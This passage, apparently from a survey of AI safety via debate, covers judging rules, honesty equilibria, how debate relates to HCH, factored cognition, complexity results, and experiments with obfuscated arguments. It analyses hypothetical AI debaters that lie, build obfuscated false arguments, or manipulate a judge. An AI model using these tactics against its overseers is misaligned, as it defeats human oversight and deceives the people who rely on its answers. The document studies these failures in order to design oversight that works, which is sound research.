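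Suppose instead that the politician announces a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples, and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the one with 8 can form only 70, so the weaker side wins about 0.2% of the time. Although the ranking has nothing to do with wages, the result still indicates which economist had more examples to choose from.

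Once the judge in this model has committed to a rule, the debaters play a zero-sum game with a definite value in each possible state of the world. Heckett and Conitzer show that it is computationally easy to work out how often a given rule favours the wrong side, but that deciding whether some rule never does so is NP-complete. So we shouldn't expect an efficient general method for finding the best rules.

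The original game leaves several other rules open, and researchers have filled them in differently. Many of the disagreements come up in *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), a question that the alignment researcher Abram Demski posted.

The verdict depends partly on whether the debaters choose their own answers. Irving and colleagues let them choose, and even agree, so that nobody earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had always pictured a yes-or-no question with one agent assigned to each side. In that version one agent has to defend a falsehood, so the two can't both be honest in equilibrium, and what matters is whether the right side wins. Assigned answers also restrict the verdict. If the agents have to defend Alaska and Hawaii as vacation destinations, Bali can't win however good it is. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate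 Progress Update* (2023) describes rules with two possible answers where the judge evaluates the whole transcript instead of a single disputed point. This should make the process less brittle, but some questions then take extreme effort to resolve, and others may be impossible.

If the debaters do choose their answers freely, the rules must settle who wins when they agree. Suppose Bali is the best destination and Alice has already named it. If the judge flips a coin for ties, Bob does best by naming Bali too, and wins half the time. Kosoy favoured this rule because both agents should then answer honestly. Demski objected that two identical answers give no training signal, and had understood ties to go to the first speaker. Under that rule, Bob is sure to lose if he repeats "Bali", so he may as well try a plausible lie. Alice gives the same answer under both rules, but the second raises her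 equilibrium probability of winning from one half to one and makes Bob's answer unreliable.

Demski thought this could also spoil the judging, because a judge who learns that the first speaker is nearly always right may stop listening to the second. He suggested hiding who answered first, and Kosoy proposed using one pair of agents to write the answers and another pair to argue about them.

The verdict also depends on whether the judge can conclude that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent who admits ignorance and successfully justifies it. For instance, Alice says that a long board game will not finish within a debate of 100 statements. She then plays to delay, and Bob plays to win quickly. If he wins in time, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice was right, and a judge who had to name a winner would be guessing from an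 unfinished game. However, optimal play might become arguing that nothing can ever be known, and Irving and colleagues say that developers could only partly measure whether this was happening.

### What the judge assumes about unchallenged claims

Suppose Alice truthfully says that there are six primes below 16, and Bob disputes her claims until the only question left is whether 13 is prime. The judge confirms that it is, so Alice wins under the rules. But a judge who asked themselves how many primes there are below 16 would have seen one prime and a series of unverified claims, which is far too little to conclude that there are six.

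Demski raised this problem using the similar case of adding a long list of numbers. He considered telling the judge to give an honest opinion, but thought this would fail both early and late in training. Early on, the judge has no reason to trust claims about half the list, so the debaters gain nothing by making them. Later, the judge believes whatever the first speaker says, and so doesn't punish a mistake even when the opponent finds one. Demski also considered counting every claim as true unless someone refutes it, but this rewards whoever gets the last word. Under a third rule, the first agent to say something the judge can see is false loses. This gives neither agent a reason to break up the sum, because every extra claim is another chance to be caught.

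Christiano answered with a rule that depends on the time left. With no time left, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 steps remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its author could have defended it in a debate of N steps. Christiano acknowledged that this assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, we know only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. How much a judge can infer from that is, in his words, "basically the open research question".

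Under OpenAI's experimental rules at the end of 2019, if a debate about X ran into a disagreement about Y, the debaters moved on to a shorter debate about Y, and the judge decided the winner from that shorter debate alone. The prime-counting game works in the same way. Under such rules, the debate value is not the judge's considered opinion of the original question, because the judge may never form one.

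In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) considered a judge who weighs each claim on its merits and assumes nothing about whether the debaters could defend it, and concluded that "This just gets us NP". For example, Alice may need enormous computing power to find a short route through many cities, but the judge can check its length by adding up the distances. The judge checks only the opening answer, and the later statements only help to avoid errors in that check. For primes, the judge can't check Alice's claim about half the range, so the judge gives it no weight.

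Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments why a judge like this would need more than one step. Demski replied with the example of a judge who approves any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. If the debate ends after one statement, this judge gets the most persuasive route rather than a short one, so a second debater has to point out the trick. Shah accepted that one step wouldn't be enough for this judge.

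In the same comments, Demski distinguished two kinds of honesty. A statement is honest in the weaker sense if no single honest reply would make the judge reject it, and in the stronger sense if it would survive a debate of many steps. A judge who trusts the debaters only in the weaker sense can accept a route through the cities, because one reply is enough to expose a wrong distance, but can't accept the total of an exponentially large computation. Demski hoped to reach the stronger kind in stages, by training debaters to be honest in the weaker sense, freezing them, and letting the judge consult them while training the next generation, so that the judge could check more in one step. But he didn't claim to have a training method for even the first stage.

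### Demski's argument from defeaters

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also gives a reason to use debate that doesn't depend on breaking questions into parts. It starts from the worry that the option a human rates most highly may still be terrible, because the human can't evaluate it properly. The argument has these steps:

1. If an option is bad enough, some explanation would convince the human that it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a *defeater*. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed this premise as the "No Indescribable Hellworld" hypothesis.
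2. Bad arguments have defeaters too. This includes bad defeaters, and bad defeaters of defeaters, at every level.
3. Good arguments have no honest defeaters. Demski made this assumption explicit only in the comments.
4. If debaters can find defeaters, and the scoring punishes anyone whose argument is defeated, then a dishonest argument doesn't pay.

Demski supports the first premise by asking what it could mean for something to violate our values if nobody could ever explain the violation to us, though he admits that the premise isn't clearly true. A commenter pointed out that a flaw can have a simple description without the human seeing that the description applies to this argument. The premises require both, and Demski's reason mainly supports the existence of a simple description.

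For the fourth step, Demski changed the payoffs. After each turn, the judge evaluates only the new statement, assuming that nobody will defeat it. If the statement seems to be a decisive defeater, its author gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns nothing.

In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the scores are −2 and +1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This convinces the judge again, the second AI concedes, and both finish on −1.

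The penalty for an exposed lie is 2 points because the debate may stop before anyone can answer the lie. Suppose the debate stops after each turn with probability p, and the opponent always exposes a lie if the debate continues. A lie earns 1 point immediately. With a 1-point penalty, lying scores 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always better than the zero points for conceding. With a 2-point penalty, it scores 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. If p is 10%, the averages are +0.1 and −0.8.

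The same penalty can deter an honest debater from exposing a lie. Doing so earns 1 point but risks losing 2 if the liar responds with another convincing falsehood, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below one half. Vojtech Kovarik, another researcher, had warned that non-zero-sum payoffs could lead debaters to overlook each other's flaws. Demski agreed that this was a concern whenever the players aren't already honest. If convincing lies are always available, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain a little by making the other lose more.

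### When every argument has a convincing rebuttal

Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring is good enough if chains of rebuttals come to an end. An honest debater would then eventually say something that has no convincing reply, honest or dishonest, and would win if the debate is long enough to reach that point. Demski agreed that honesty would be an equilibrium under this condition and dishonesty would not.

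The verdict of an ideally played debate depends on what the rules count as a reply. Demski gave the example of an honest player who defends 2 + 2 = 4 by claiming that 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Without disputing any of these claims, the opponent argues that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 is one less. If asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can continue in the same way forever. Shah preferred rules that force each side to attack a specific claim made by the other.

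Demski was more worried about a human who can be talked into or out of anything, so that even an honest argument has some convincing but dishonest rebuttal. Shah replied that in this case "there is no possible scoring rule" that makes honesty the only equilibrium. The players learn about honesty only from how the judge reacts. If every statement has a convincing rebuttal, the reactions to honest and dishonest statements look alike. We could then swap some statements in an honest strategy for false ones that do equally well with the judge, without changing any scores. So if the honest strategy is an equilibrium, the altered one is too.

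Under Demski's own scoring, the first player could open with a lie and the second would concede, because an honest objection would only invite another convincing lie. Shah suspected that under any scoring based on the judge's reactions, either the second player concedes like this or whoever speaks last wins.

Shah's argument is informal, but it seems right for the case it covers. It shows only that nothing in the game would select honesty, which leaves open whether honesty could be an equilibrium. Information from outside the debate could select it. Demski, for example, imagined a tool for inspecting a neural network, which would let developers penalize lying directly. The other solution is to assume that the worst case doesn't occur. The rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* make honesty a *dominant strategy*, one that does best whatever the opponent does, but they take the human's judgment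 of the final subclaim as given, so no further rebuttal can overturn it. They also apply only to questions whose answers don't depend on small errors in the parts.

Demski conceded that his reason for giving up zero-sum payoffs required "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall". His scoring helps only if a losing player can nearly always find a convincing reply, but in that case the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Shah had claimed that Demski's premises imply weak factored cognition, which says roughly that every correct answer has a breakdown the human could check, but he conceded that they don't. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the true answer is fish, no argument could establish it.

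They agreed that debate might still lead to honesty in practice if dishonest rebuttals are harder to find than honest ones. Demski pictured training that settles into honest habits, where a debater could do better only by learning to lie well in a single step. But this claim about training doesn't help define an idealized verdict, because ideal players find every rebuttal that exists. Demski said the exchange had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate. He had been treating convincing lies as hard to find, and now saw that any claim about an honest equilibrium requires that none exist.

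## The argument that the two verdicts coincide, and what it assumes

If well-played debates always reached HCH's verdicts, a developer who trusted HCH would have reason to trust debate too. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski says a proof that debates do so would give some assurance about what debate achieves. But he is unsure whether HCH is the right standard and whether debate approximates it.

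A commenter sketched an argument for the connection in the discussion of Demski's question about how to judge debates. Suppose every copy of the human in HCH has X minutes, and so does the judge of the debate. The commenter thought that the two procedures then "seem equivalent" in the limit, for two reasons:

1. HCH can easily discover the equilibrium of the debate.
2. The judge can settle a debate about what HCH would do.

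The commenter added that the training methods also look extremely similar, and that they differ less from each other than possible versions of the same method do.

### How HCH can simulate a debate

Suppose Hugh receives the transcript of an unfinished debate and has to say who will win if both sides play as well as possible. On Alice's turn, he asks copies of himself the same question about each statement she could make next, and answers "Alice" if any copy does. On Bob's turn, he asks about each statement Bob could make, and answers "Bob" if any copy does. A copy who receives a finished transcript reads it and picks the winner as the judge would.

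Hugh can ask about a statement one character at a time, which takes 27 questions per character if the alphabet is 26 letters and a space. He can't ask about every possible statement separately, because there are about 10^143 statements of 100 characters. At one character per level, a debate of ten such statements needs a tree 1,000 levels deep. The transcript gets longer at every level and has a maximum length, so the queries are well-founded and HCH has exactly one verdict about who wins.

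This tree also reproduces the judge's weaknesses. If some strange string of words would persuade the judge of anything, a copy of the judge somewhere in the tree will read it and report a win for whoever wrote it.

### How a debate can check a tree

For the second claim, suppose Alice says that HCH would answer q with a. She lists the questions Hugh would ask, HCH's reply to each, and the conclusion he would draw. Bob can dispute one of the replies, and the debate then moves to that subquestion. He can instead say that Hugh would have asked something else or drawn a different conclusion, and the judge then does Hugh's work on that one question to see who is right. If Alice's answer is false, she has either misdescribed what Hugh does or given at least one false reply. So Bob can always dispute a false claim, until the debate reaches one that the judge can test.

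The argument works only if HCH has a single verdict on q and every path Bob might follow reaches a leaf before the debate runs out of time. Alice and Bob also need to know what HCH would say at every point they might reach. The judge must be Hugh, or someone who answers as he does, and must start in the same state as the copies. A judge who has just heard a long debate about HCH is no longer in that state, so it would be safer to give the final test to someone who has seen only that one question and its replies.

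Later theoretical work on debate builds on this half of the argument. According to Irving, this work starts from a long computation that consults a human, typically a recursive tree, and assumes that running it in full would give a safe answer. Debate is then a way to skip most of the steps.

### Two procedures can simulate each other and still disagree

Let D(q) be the answer that wins a well-played debate about q, and let HCH(q) be HCH's answer to q. The commenter's two claims then say that

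HCH("Which answer wins a debate about q?") = D(q)

D("What would HCH answer to q?") = HCH(q).

Neither equation implies that HCH(q) = D(q), because the questions on the left are different from q.

For example, let q be "Is 8,051 prime?", and suppose Hugh tests for primes by having his copies try every number from 2 to 50 as a divisor. None of them divides 8,051, so HCH's answer is "prime". In a debate, Alice says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the judge checks the multiplication, and "not prime" wins. Both of the commenter's claims still hold. If HCH is used to predict which answer would win the debate, Hugh goes through the possible statements, including "83 × 97", and correctly reports that "not prime" wins. If Alice and Bob debate what HCH's answer to q would be, "prime" wins, because no copy of Hugh tries 83 when answering q.

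The argument shows that each procedure can reproduce the other's results when asked to, which is a good reason to think that they are similarly powerful. For their verdicts on q to match, we must also assume either that Hugh answers q by simulating a debate or that the judge treats q as a question about HCH. A developer could instruct Hugh or the judge to do this, but the verdicts would then agree because of the instructions.

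### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they match up the parts of the two systems. They divide amplification into an Answerer, a Questioner that splits up the question, and a Checker that combines the replies. The Answerer corresponds to one debater and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner corresponds more loosely to the other debater, because it learns to imitate subquestions that people wrote, while a debater learns by trying to beat its opponent.

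This also changes what each method assumes about people. Debate assumes that lying to a human judge is harder than arguing against the lie, while basic amplification assumes that lying is harder than it is for a human to think of questions that challenge the lie. Irving points out that people may struggle to find a subquestion that exposes an error in the tree.

Irving has also said that a single debate transcript corresponds to a single path through amplification's tree. HCH answers every subquestion Hugh asks, whereas a debate explores only the disputed ones. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, suggested that the judge can still hear about everything that matters. In her example, debaters discussing a vacation will mention the passport, the expedited service and the price of the flights, so they "surface all the considerations" along one path.

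Irving and colleagues were less sure about judgments that combine separate lines of evidence. One debater can summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. Someone at the top of an HCH tree might read full reports on a trip's cost and weather and decide that the sunshine is worth the money. A debate about the same trip could end in a dispute over whether the flight costs $900. The judge could settle that correctly without weighing the price against the weather, unless a debater challenged the weighing itself.

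### Finding a decomposition and checking one

In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah distinguishes two hypotheses about splitting up hard questions:

- *Strong factored cognition*: for any question, the human can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers to get the right one.
- *Weak factored cognition*: for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of decompositions that the human can check. The human can verify the leaves directly, and can verify every other node by assuming that the answers below it are correct. The human also never accepts a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers.

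HCH needs the strong version because only the human chooses the subquestions. Amplification needs it too, because the model learns from a human who splits up questions and combines the answers. Debate needs only the weak version if the debaters are capable enough to find the tree.

Shah's proof uses the tree as a strategy for an honest Alice. She states the correct answer and the subanswers that support it. Bob has to concede or dispute one of the subanswers. If he disputes one, Alice defends it in the same way, one level closer to a leaf. If the tree is finite, continued disputes eventually reach a leaf, the judge verifies it, and Alice wins. She can't do better than always winning, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy. If both players choose their answers at the same time, honesty wins at least half the time, which is the most either player can guarantee.

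The final condition in the weak version lets Bob expose a false answer. If all of Alice's subanswers were correct, the judge would reject her conclusion. So she has to include a false subanswer, and Bob can trace the error through the subanswers beneath it.

A real debate has a maximum number of rounds, N, so the tree can be at most N levels deep. Shah thought that some questions presumably have no tree that shallow. The debaters also have to find the tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the original theory gives them unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

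Hugh can check the factors of 8,051 but doesn't find them, so for this question the strong version fails and the weak version can still hold. The strong version can also hold while the weak version fails, because the strong version concerns only the decompositions Hugh picks himself. He might reach the right answer with his own decomposition but accept a wrong answer if a debater shows him a misleading decomposition that he would never have chosen.

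If both versions hold for a question, and the debaters are capable and have enough time, then HCH and debate both return the correct answer, so they agree. This is a better argument for agreement than mutual simulation, but it assumes the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the procedure. Demski considered defining "correct" as "what HCH would say", but said that such answers wouldn't necessarily win in his version of debate. The 8,051 example shows why they might not win in other versions either. Under that definition "prime" is correct, but the judge accepts "not prime" after a valid multiplication, which violates the last condition of the weak version.

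### Searching for a decomposition by brute force

Shah noted that the weak version might imply the strong one, because the human could search through all possible decomposition trees. Whether this argument holds depends on how much computation we allow.

Wei Dai raised the issue with the example of designing a strong cryptosystem, where one subtask is to try to break a candidate design. Basic amplification seems to require an overseer who is an expert at breaking codes, whereas the judge of a debate only has to recognize a successful attack.

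One reply in the discussion with Irving was that amplification can copy trial and error without such expertise. To solve a task, the human asks for two solutions to it, generates a random candidate as a third, and takes the best of the three. The subtasks repeat the original question, so the tree needs a budget to end. With n levels, it tries 2^n − 1 random candidates. If the task is to guess a 100-bit key, the chance of success is about 63% with 100 levels and above 99.9% with 103.

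According to the reply, this breakdown is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it selects whatever the human rates most highly. That is harmless when the task is to find a key, which either opens the lock or doesn't. If the task is to write a persuasive case for a policy, the same search finds the case that best persuades the human, whether or not it is true. Brute force can therefore make up for a lack of ideas only where the human can reliably check the results.

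### Harth's cognition spaces

Harth built a formal model of the difference between finding an explanation and checking one. In this model, a *cognition space* for a particular human is a set of statements and a function that gives each statement a difficulty, meaning how hard it is for that human to verify. An *explanation* of a statement is a list of other statements, together with the claim that they imply it. A statement can have many explanations, and some use much easier statements than others.

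In Harth's idealized debate, the first agent gives an answer and an explanation. The second agent picks any statement in the explanation, including the claim that the other statements imply the answer. The first agent then explains that statement or ends the debate. The judge has to verify only the last statement, and the second agent wins if the judge is at all unsure of it.

So the second agent heads for the hardest statement it can reach, and the first agent chooses explanations that keep that statement as easy as possible. If we set the scale so that 1 is the greatest difficulty the human can handle, the first agent can defend a true answer when

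min_T max_p d(p) ≤ 1.

Here T is a complete plan of explanations the first agent could prepare, p is a path the second agent could take through it, and d(p) is the difficulty of the last statement on that path.

Harth proved that this condition holds exactly when the answer belongs to a set that we can build in stages. Stage 0 contains the statements that the human can verify directly. Each later stage adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements from the stage before. The set describes what an ideal debate can establish, and its definition doesn't mention the debaters. What HCH can establish has no similar description, because HCH can fail on a question with an easy explanation if no copy thinks of that explanation.

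One of Harth's examples is the proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying the primes in any finite list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list. The proof is easy to follow, but many people who had never seen it wouldn't think to ask whether they could construct a new prime from a finite list. For a question like "What is 987 × 123?", though, HCH and debate might use the same decomposition.

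As an exercise, Harth asks readers to invent a space where a copy in HCH will probably miss an easy explanation. Suppose an answer has 10,000 possible explanations and only one is easy enough. If the copy can inspect 100 of them at random, it finds the easy one 1% of the time. The first agent in an ideal debate can inspect all 10,000, so it always finds the easy one.

Harth concludes that debate in the limit is roughly HCH plus a *decomposition oracle*, a hypothetical source of the best decomposition of any question. Without the oracle, HCH's tree for a mathematical proof would be much larger and less elegant than the debater's, but the two would be almost identical if every copy could use it. He also argues that a single "Factored Cognition Hypothesis" makes no sense, because no one requirement fits both procedures.

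The 1% figure is for a copy that searches alone. If it asked 100 further copies to inspect 100 different explanations each, they would cover all 10,000. Harth still leaned against the view that HCH would be superintelligent, because people get better at splitting up problems and form new concepts as they learn, which is hard for copies that keep starting again. One reviewer of his work was unconvinced, because if each human consults two others, a tree 99 levels deep contains about 10^30 humans, and the reviewer thought that methods closer to brute force would be much more feasible at that scale.

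Harth's model assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, so it leaves open whether the procedures agree on questions that have none. His theorem also covers only the case where the first agent tells the truth. To deal with lies, he assumes that every explanation of a false statement contains another false statement. The second agent can then keep pointing to false statements until the end, and the lie succeeds only if the last one looks certain to the judge. Even so, he suspected that using these rules literally would be "a recipe for disaster". The first agent might stop following the rules and manipulate the judge, and the second agent couldn't warn the judge because the rules only let it point to statements.

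### Arguments that go in circles

Another way to connect the procedures is to use the HCH tree behind an answer as the argument in a debate, with the replies Hugh received as the reasons for each claim. In the discussion under the market-making proposal, Demski objected that clever debaters could instead argue in a circle, for instance by using 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8 to support each other. An HCH tree with well-founded queries contains no such circle. If circular arguments can win debates, trusting HCH no longer justifies trusting debate.

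One reply was that debate handles circular arguments better than amplification does. A debate transcript shows every step so far, so an opponent can point out that a claim repeats an earlier one. In HCH, a copy that sees only its own question may not know that it is part of a circle. A circle longer than the debate would go undetected, but the commenter hoped that the honest debater would then reach a stalemate rather than lose. The honest debater could also say early on that there isn't enough time to settle the question.

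This is a reason to prefer debate, but it doesn't show that the two verdicts coincide. If a circular argument misleads HCH and an opponent exposes it in a debate, the verdicts differ.

Another commenter proposed that debaters should give up points each time they choose to pursue a statement further. By default, the judge wouldn't trust a disputed claim. A debater who says that 8 − 5 = 3 can give up points to have the judge count up from 5 to 8, and wins, whereas one who says that 8 − 5 = 2 can keep giving up points without reaching a claim that the judge can confirm.

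Demski was more worried about arguments that continue forever without repeating themselves. The commenter expected the payments to work against these too. An answer supported only by an infinite tree would lose to an answer with a finite tree and draw with an answer that has no support. Demski found this exciting and thought it might largely address his concerns. If the rule works, it removes arguments that no finite HCH tree could contain, but debaters could still choose a different finite argument from the one Hugh would have used, as Alice did with 8,051.

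### Computational power and the depth of the tree

In one respect HCH looks more powerful than debate. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared several proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, and his *weak hch accesses exp* corrected some of those results. He modeled the human as a polynomial-time program that can consult the trained model. In his terms, a proposal *accesses* a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answers.

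| Proposal | Class it accesses | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the human | P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| Weak HCH, market making | EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time |
| Strong HCH, market making with pointers | R | All problems that a computer can decide |

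Cross-examination lets a debater put questions to the opponent, who must answer each one without seeing the earlier answers, which makes it harder to change a story to suit the question. Hubinger's new results are lower bounds, so some proposals may be more powerful than the table shows. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Computer scientists widely believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

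Weak HCH gets its advantage from its very deep tree. In Hubinger's proof, Hugh simulates a computer that runs for exponentially many steps by asking small questions, such as what is in memory cell j after step i. He works this out from the answers to a few questions about step i − 1. The chain continues down to questions about step 0, which he can answer directly. The number 2^100 has only 31 digits, so Hugh can easily read a question about step 2^100, but the chain below it is 2^100 levels long.

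A debate of polynomial length is too short to go through this chain one step at a time. Halving the run, as in the PSPACE proof, doesn't help, because Alice would have to state the computer's entire memory at the halfway point. A computer that runs for exponentially many steps can fill an exponentially large memory, which is too much for the judge to read.

If we limit the HCH tree to polynomial depth, it loses the advantage. A computer can then work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only its current path, so the tree can't solve anything outside PSPACE. Irving and colleagues had this kind of tree in mind when they described amplification as recursion of polynomial depth. In the exchange with Demski, Shah likewise said that his trees fit the PSPACE analogy only if their depth has a polynomial limit. We could instead let the debate continue for 2^100 rounds, with a judge who sees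 only the latest claims. Alice and Bob could then follow the chain all the way to step 0. The two procedures therefore match if we limit the depth of both or of neither.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that one particular human gets the same verdict from both. Hubinger's definition lets the human use a different strategy for each problem and each proposal, and in his proofs the human acts as a component of a computer. One commenter found these proofs less compelling than the original proof for debate, because nobody expects the proposals to work by simulating computers in practice. Hubinger presented the proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful each proposal is in theory.

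The idealization also describes human limits poorly. A commenter pointed out that a person can solve small examples of problems that probably take exponential time in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which takes only polynomial time. Another commenter argued that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, nobody can build systems that behave as these equilibria require, so safety arguments about the equilibria don't cover real systems. The reply was that this is right, but that developers could look for guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

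Debate gets some of its power from the competition between its agents. When a computation can only query human judgment as a black box, two competing agents can convince a limited judge of any result in PSPACE, but one agent generally can't. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, shows that one agent is enough if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers were wrong, or if those answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

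### Combining amplification and debate

Developers could also make the two procedures more alike. Irving and colleagues suggest training the Questioner in amplification to help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, which would make the Questioner behave more like an opponent. Debate could be made more like amplification by training debaters partly on statements that people wrote. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes another hybrid, which amplifies the judge by letting the judge consult an earlier generation of debaters.

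Amplification already resembles debate if it uses reinforcement learning. According to a reply to Irving, the model produces two answers, and the human asks it subquestions while choosing the better one. The main remaining difference is that debaters answer subquestions in whatever way supports their own side.

According to the reply, this is debate's main advantage, because it affects which subquestions come up in training. A tree ten levels deep with ten subquestions at every node has ten billion leaves. If only one leaf contains an error, amplification may never visit it during training, but a debater who knows where the error is can reach it in ten steps.

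Hubinger proposed a hybrid in which the debaters' statements come from Amp(M), the human who consults the model M. Training rewards M for winning the debate and also makes it imitate Amp(M). These two goals can conflict, as a critic showed with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose M advises a human who dislikes paper and plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. At the game's equilibrium the human plays all three moves equally often, so M has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. But a model that imitates the human would recommend each move 33% of the time.

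Imitation alone would take the model further from the equilibrium with every round. If M starts by recommending the three moves equally, the human plays paper only 22% of the time. M then learns to recommend paper at that rate, which lowers the human's rate to 15%, and so on. In the limit, M and the human agree perfectly, but they play rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third, and never paper, so an opponent who always plays rock would never lose to them.

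The critic conceded that this might not matter for any human trustworthy enough to use in amplification, because consulting M should make such a human more capable than M alone. Hubinger wasn't very worried either, since he mostly wanted the hybrid to reach amplification's limit rather than debate's. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly identical in most cases, which would let a developer who wanted the debate equilibrium recover it by gradually shifting the training towards debate.

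## Debate rules that check a human-consulting computation chosen beforehand

The argument that a debate can check an HCH tree assumed that the debaters, Alice and Bob, know what HCH would say at every point they might reach. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they often won't know. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which this ignorance made some false arguments very hard to refute. Theorists have since changed the rules of debate and stated more explicitly what a debate is supposed to verify.

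### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano tested the original rules with human debaters and human judges, using physics problems about, for example, icebergs, a train on a circular track, or a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, often judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. After that, Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions in a screening test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges were careful but still needed the debate.

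Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block several dishonest tactics that had worked under the original ones. A debater could avoid giving precise answers, so the new rules required both sides to state explicit claims and object to specific claims by the opponent. A debater could also make true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, so the new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Barnes and Christiano also scored claims about probability by their accuracy instead of counting wins, because a debater who gives a 99.99% chance to something with a 98% chance of happening looks better than an honest opponent 98% of the time.

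None of this stopped *obfuscated arguments*. These are false arguments with many steps, of which only a few are wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob may be certain that Alice's conclusion is false, but he can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither debater can settle. She makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second is false, and if A is false, only the first is. She can defend each claim the same way, using a new statement, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so a random check has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

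An honest argument can look just like this to a judge. An honest Alice may also need a thousand steps, and a dishonest Bob can say that one of them must be wrong but he doesn't know which. The only difference is that checking a single step has a small chance of finding a mistake in the dishonest argument and no chance in the honest one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Nobody had systematically shown these arguments to other experts, so we don't know how often a different expert would have found the mistake. The honest arguments were also unwieldy. Two that they wrote out had around 30 questions each, with less than half of the tree expanded. At the leaves, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

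This is a problem even if weak factored cognition is true, meaning that every correct answer has a tree the human could check. In Shah's proof, Bob defeats a false answer by tracing the error down Alice's tree. But an expert may know that an answer is wrong from years of solving similar problems, and this knowledge may not help with the steps Alice has chosen. The expert may also be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

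Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw that makes the conclusion wrong, either because the argument is small or because its conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which contains the problems whose solutions a randomized program can check quickly. Barnes and Christiano thought amplification might have the same limitation, since a decomposition can include subquestions that the model can't answer.

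Ideal players find every flaw, so the value of a debate between them is unaffected. But developers can't train ideal players, so theorists needed rules under which an honest debater with ordinary resources still wins.

### Stating the target in advance

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from a computation M. This is a set of instructions that someone could carry out step by step, and some of the steps ask a human for a judgment. They represent the human as an *oracle* O, a black box that returns an answer to any question M puts to it. For a yes-or-no question x, the correct answer is whatever M returns when O answers its questions, written

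M^O(x).

The human's judgments therefore define correctness, so O cannot be wrong. A debate is a way to find out what M would return with less work than running M.

If the debate meets the conditions of the relevant theorem, honest play gives the verdict of M, the computation chosen beforehand. This is the HCH verdict when M is an HCH tree with a fixed budget, but may differ from it when M is another computation.

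For the traveller with circular preferences, M could be the tree that returns Hawaii or the one that returns Alaska, depending on which pair comes first. A debate with the same traveller as judge can verify either result. The theorems apply equally to both trees, so someone has to choose M before the debate begins.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their debates *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs little more computation than running M once, and the judge needs far less. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

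In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of M. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments this takes doesn't grow with the length of the computation. For instance, to train a model to write legal contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, a developer could show human raters a small, fixed number of sentences instead of the whole contract.

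Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write everything out, and Bob has time to check each step against what M requires until he reaches the mistake. But the human-checkable argument then has to be short enough for Alice to write in full. This rules out HCH trees with billions of leaves and gives up much of debate's original appeal.

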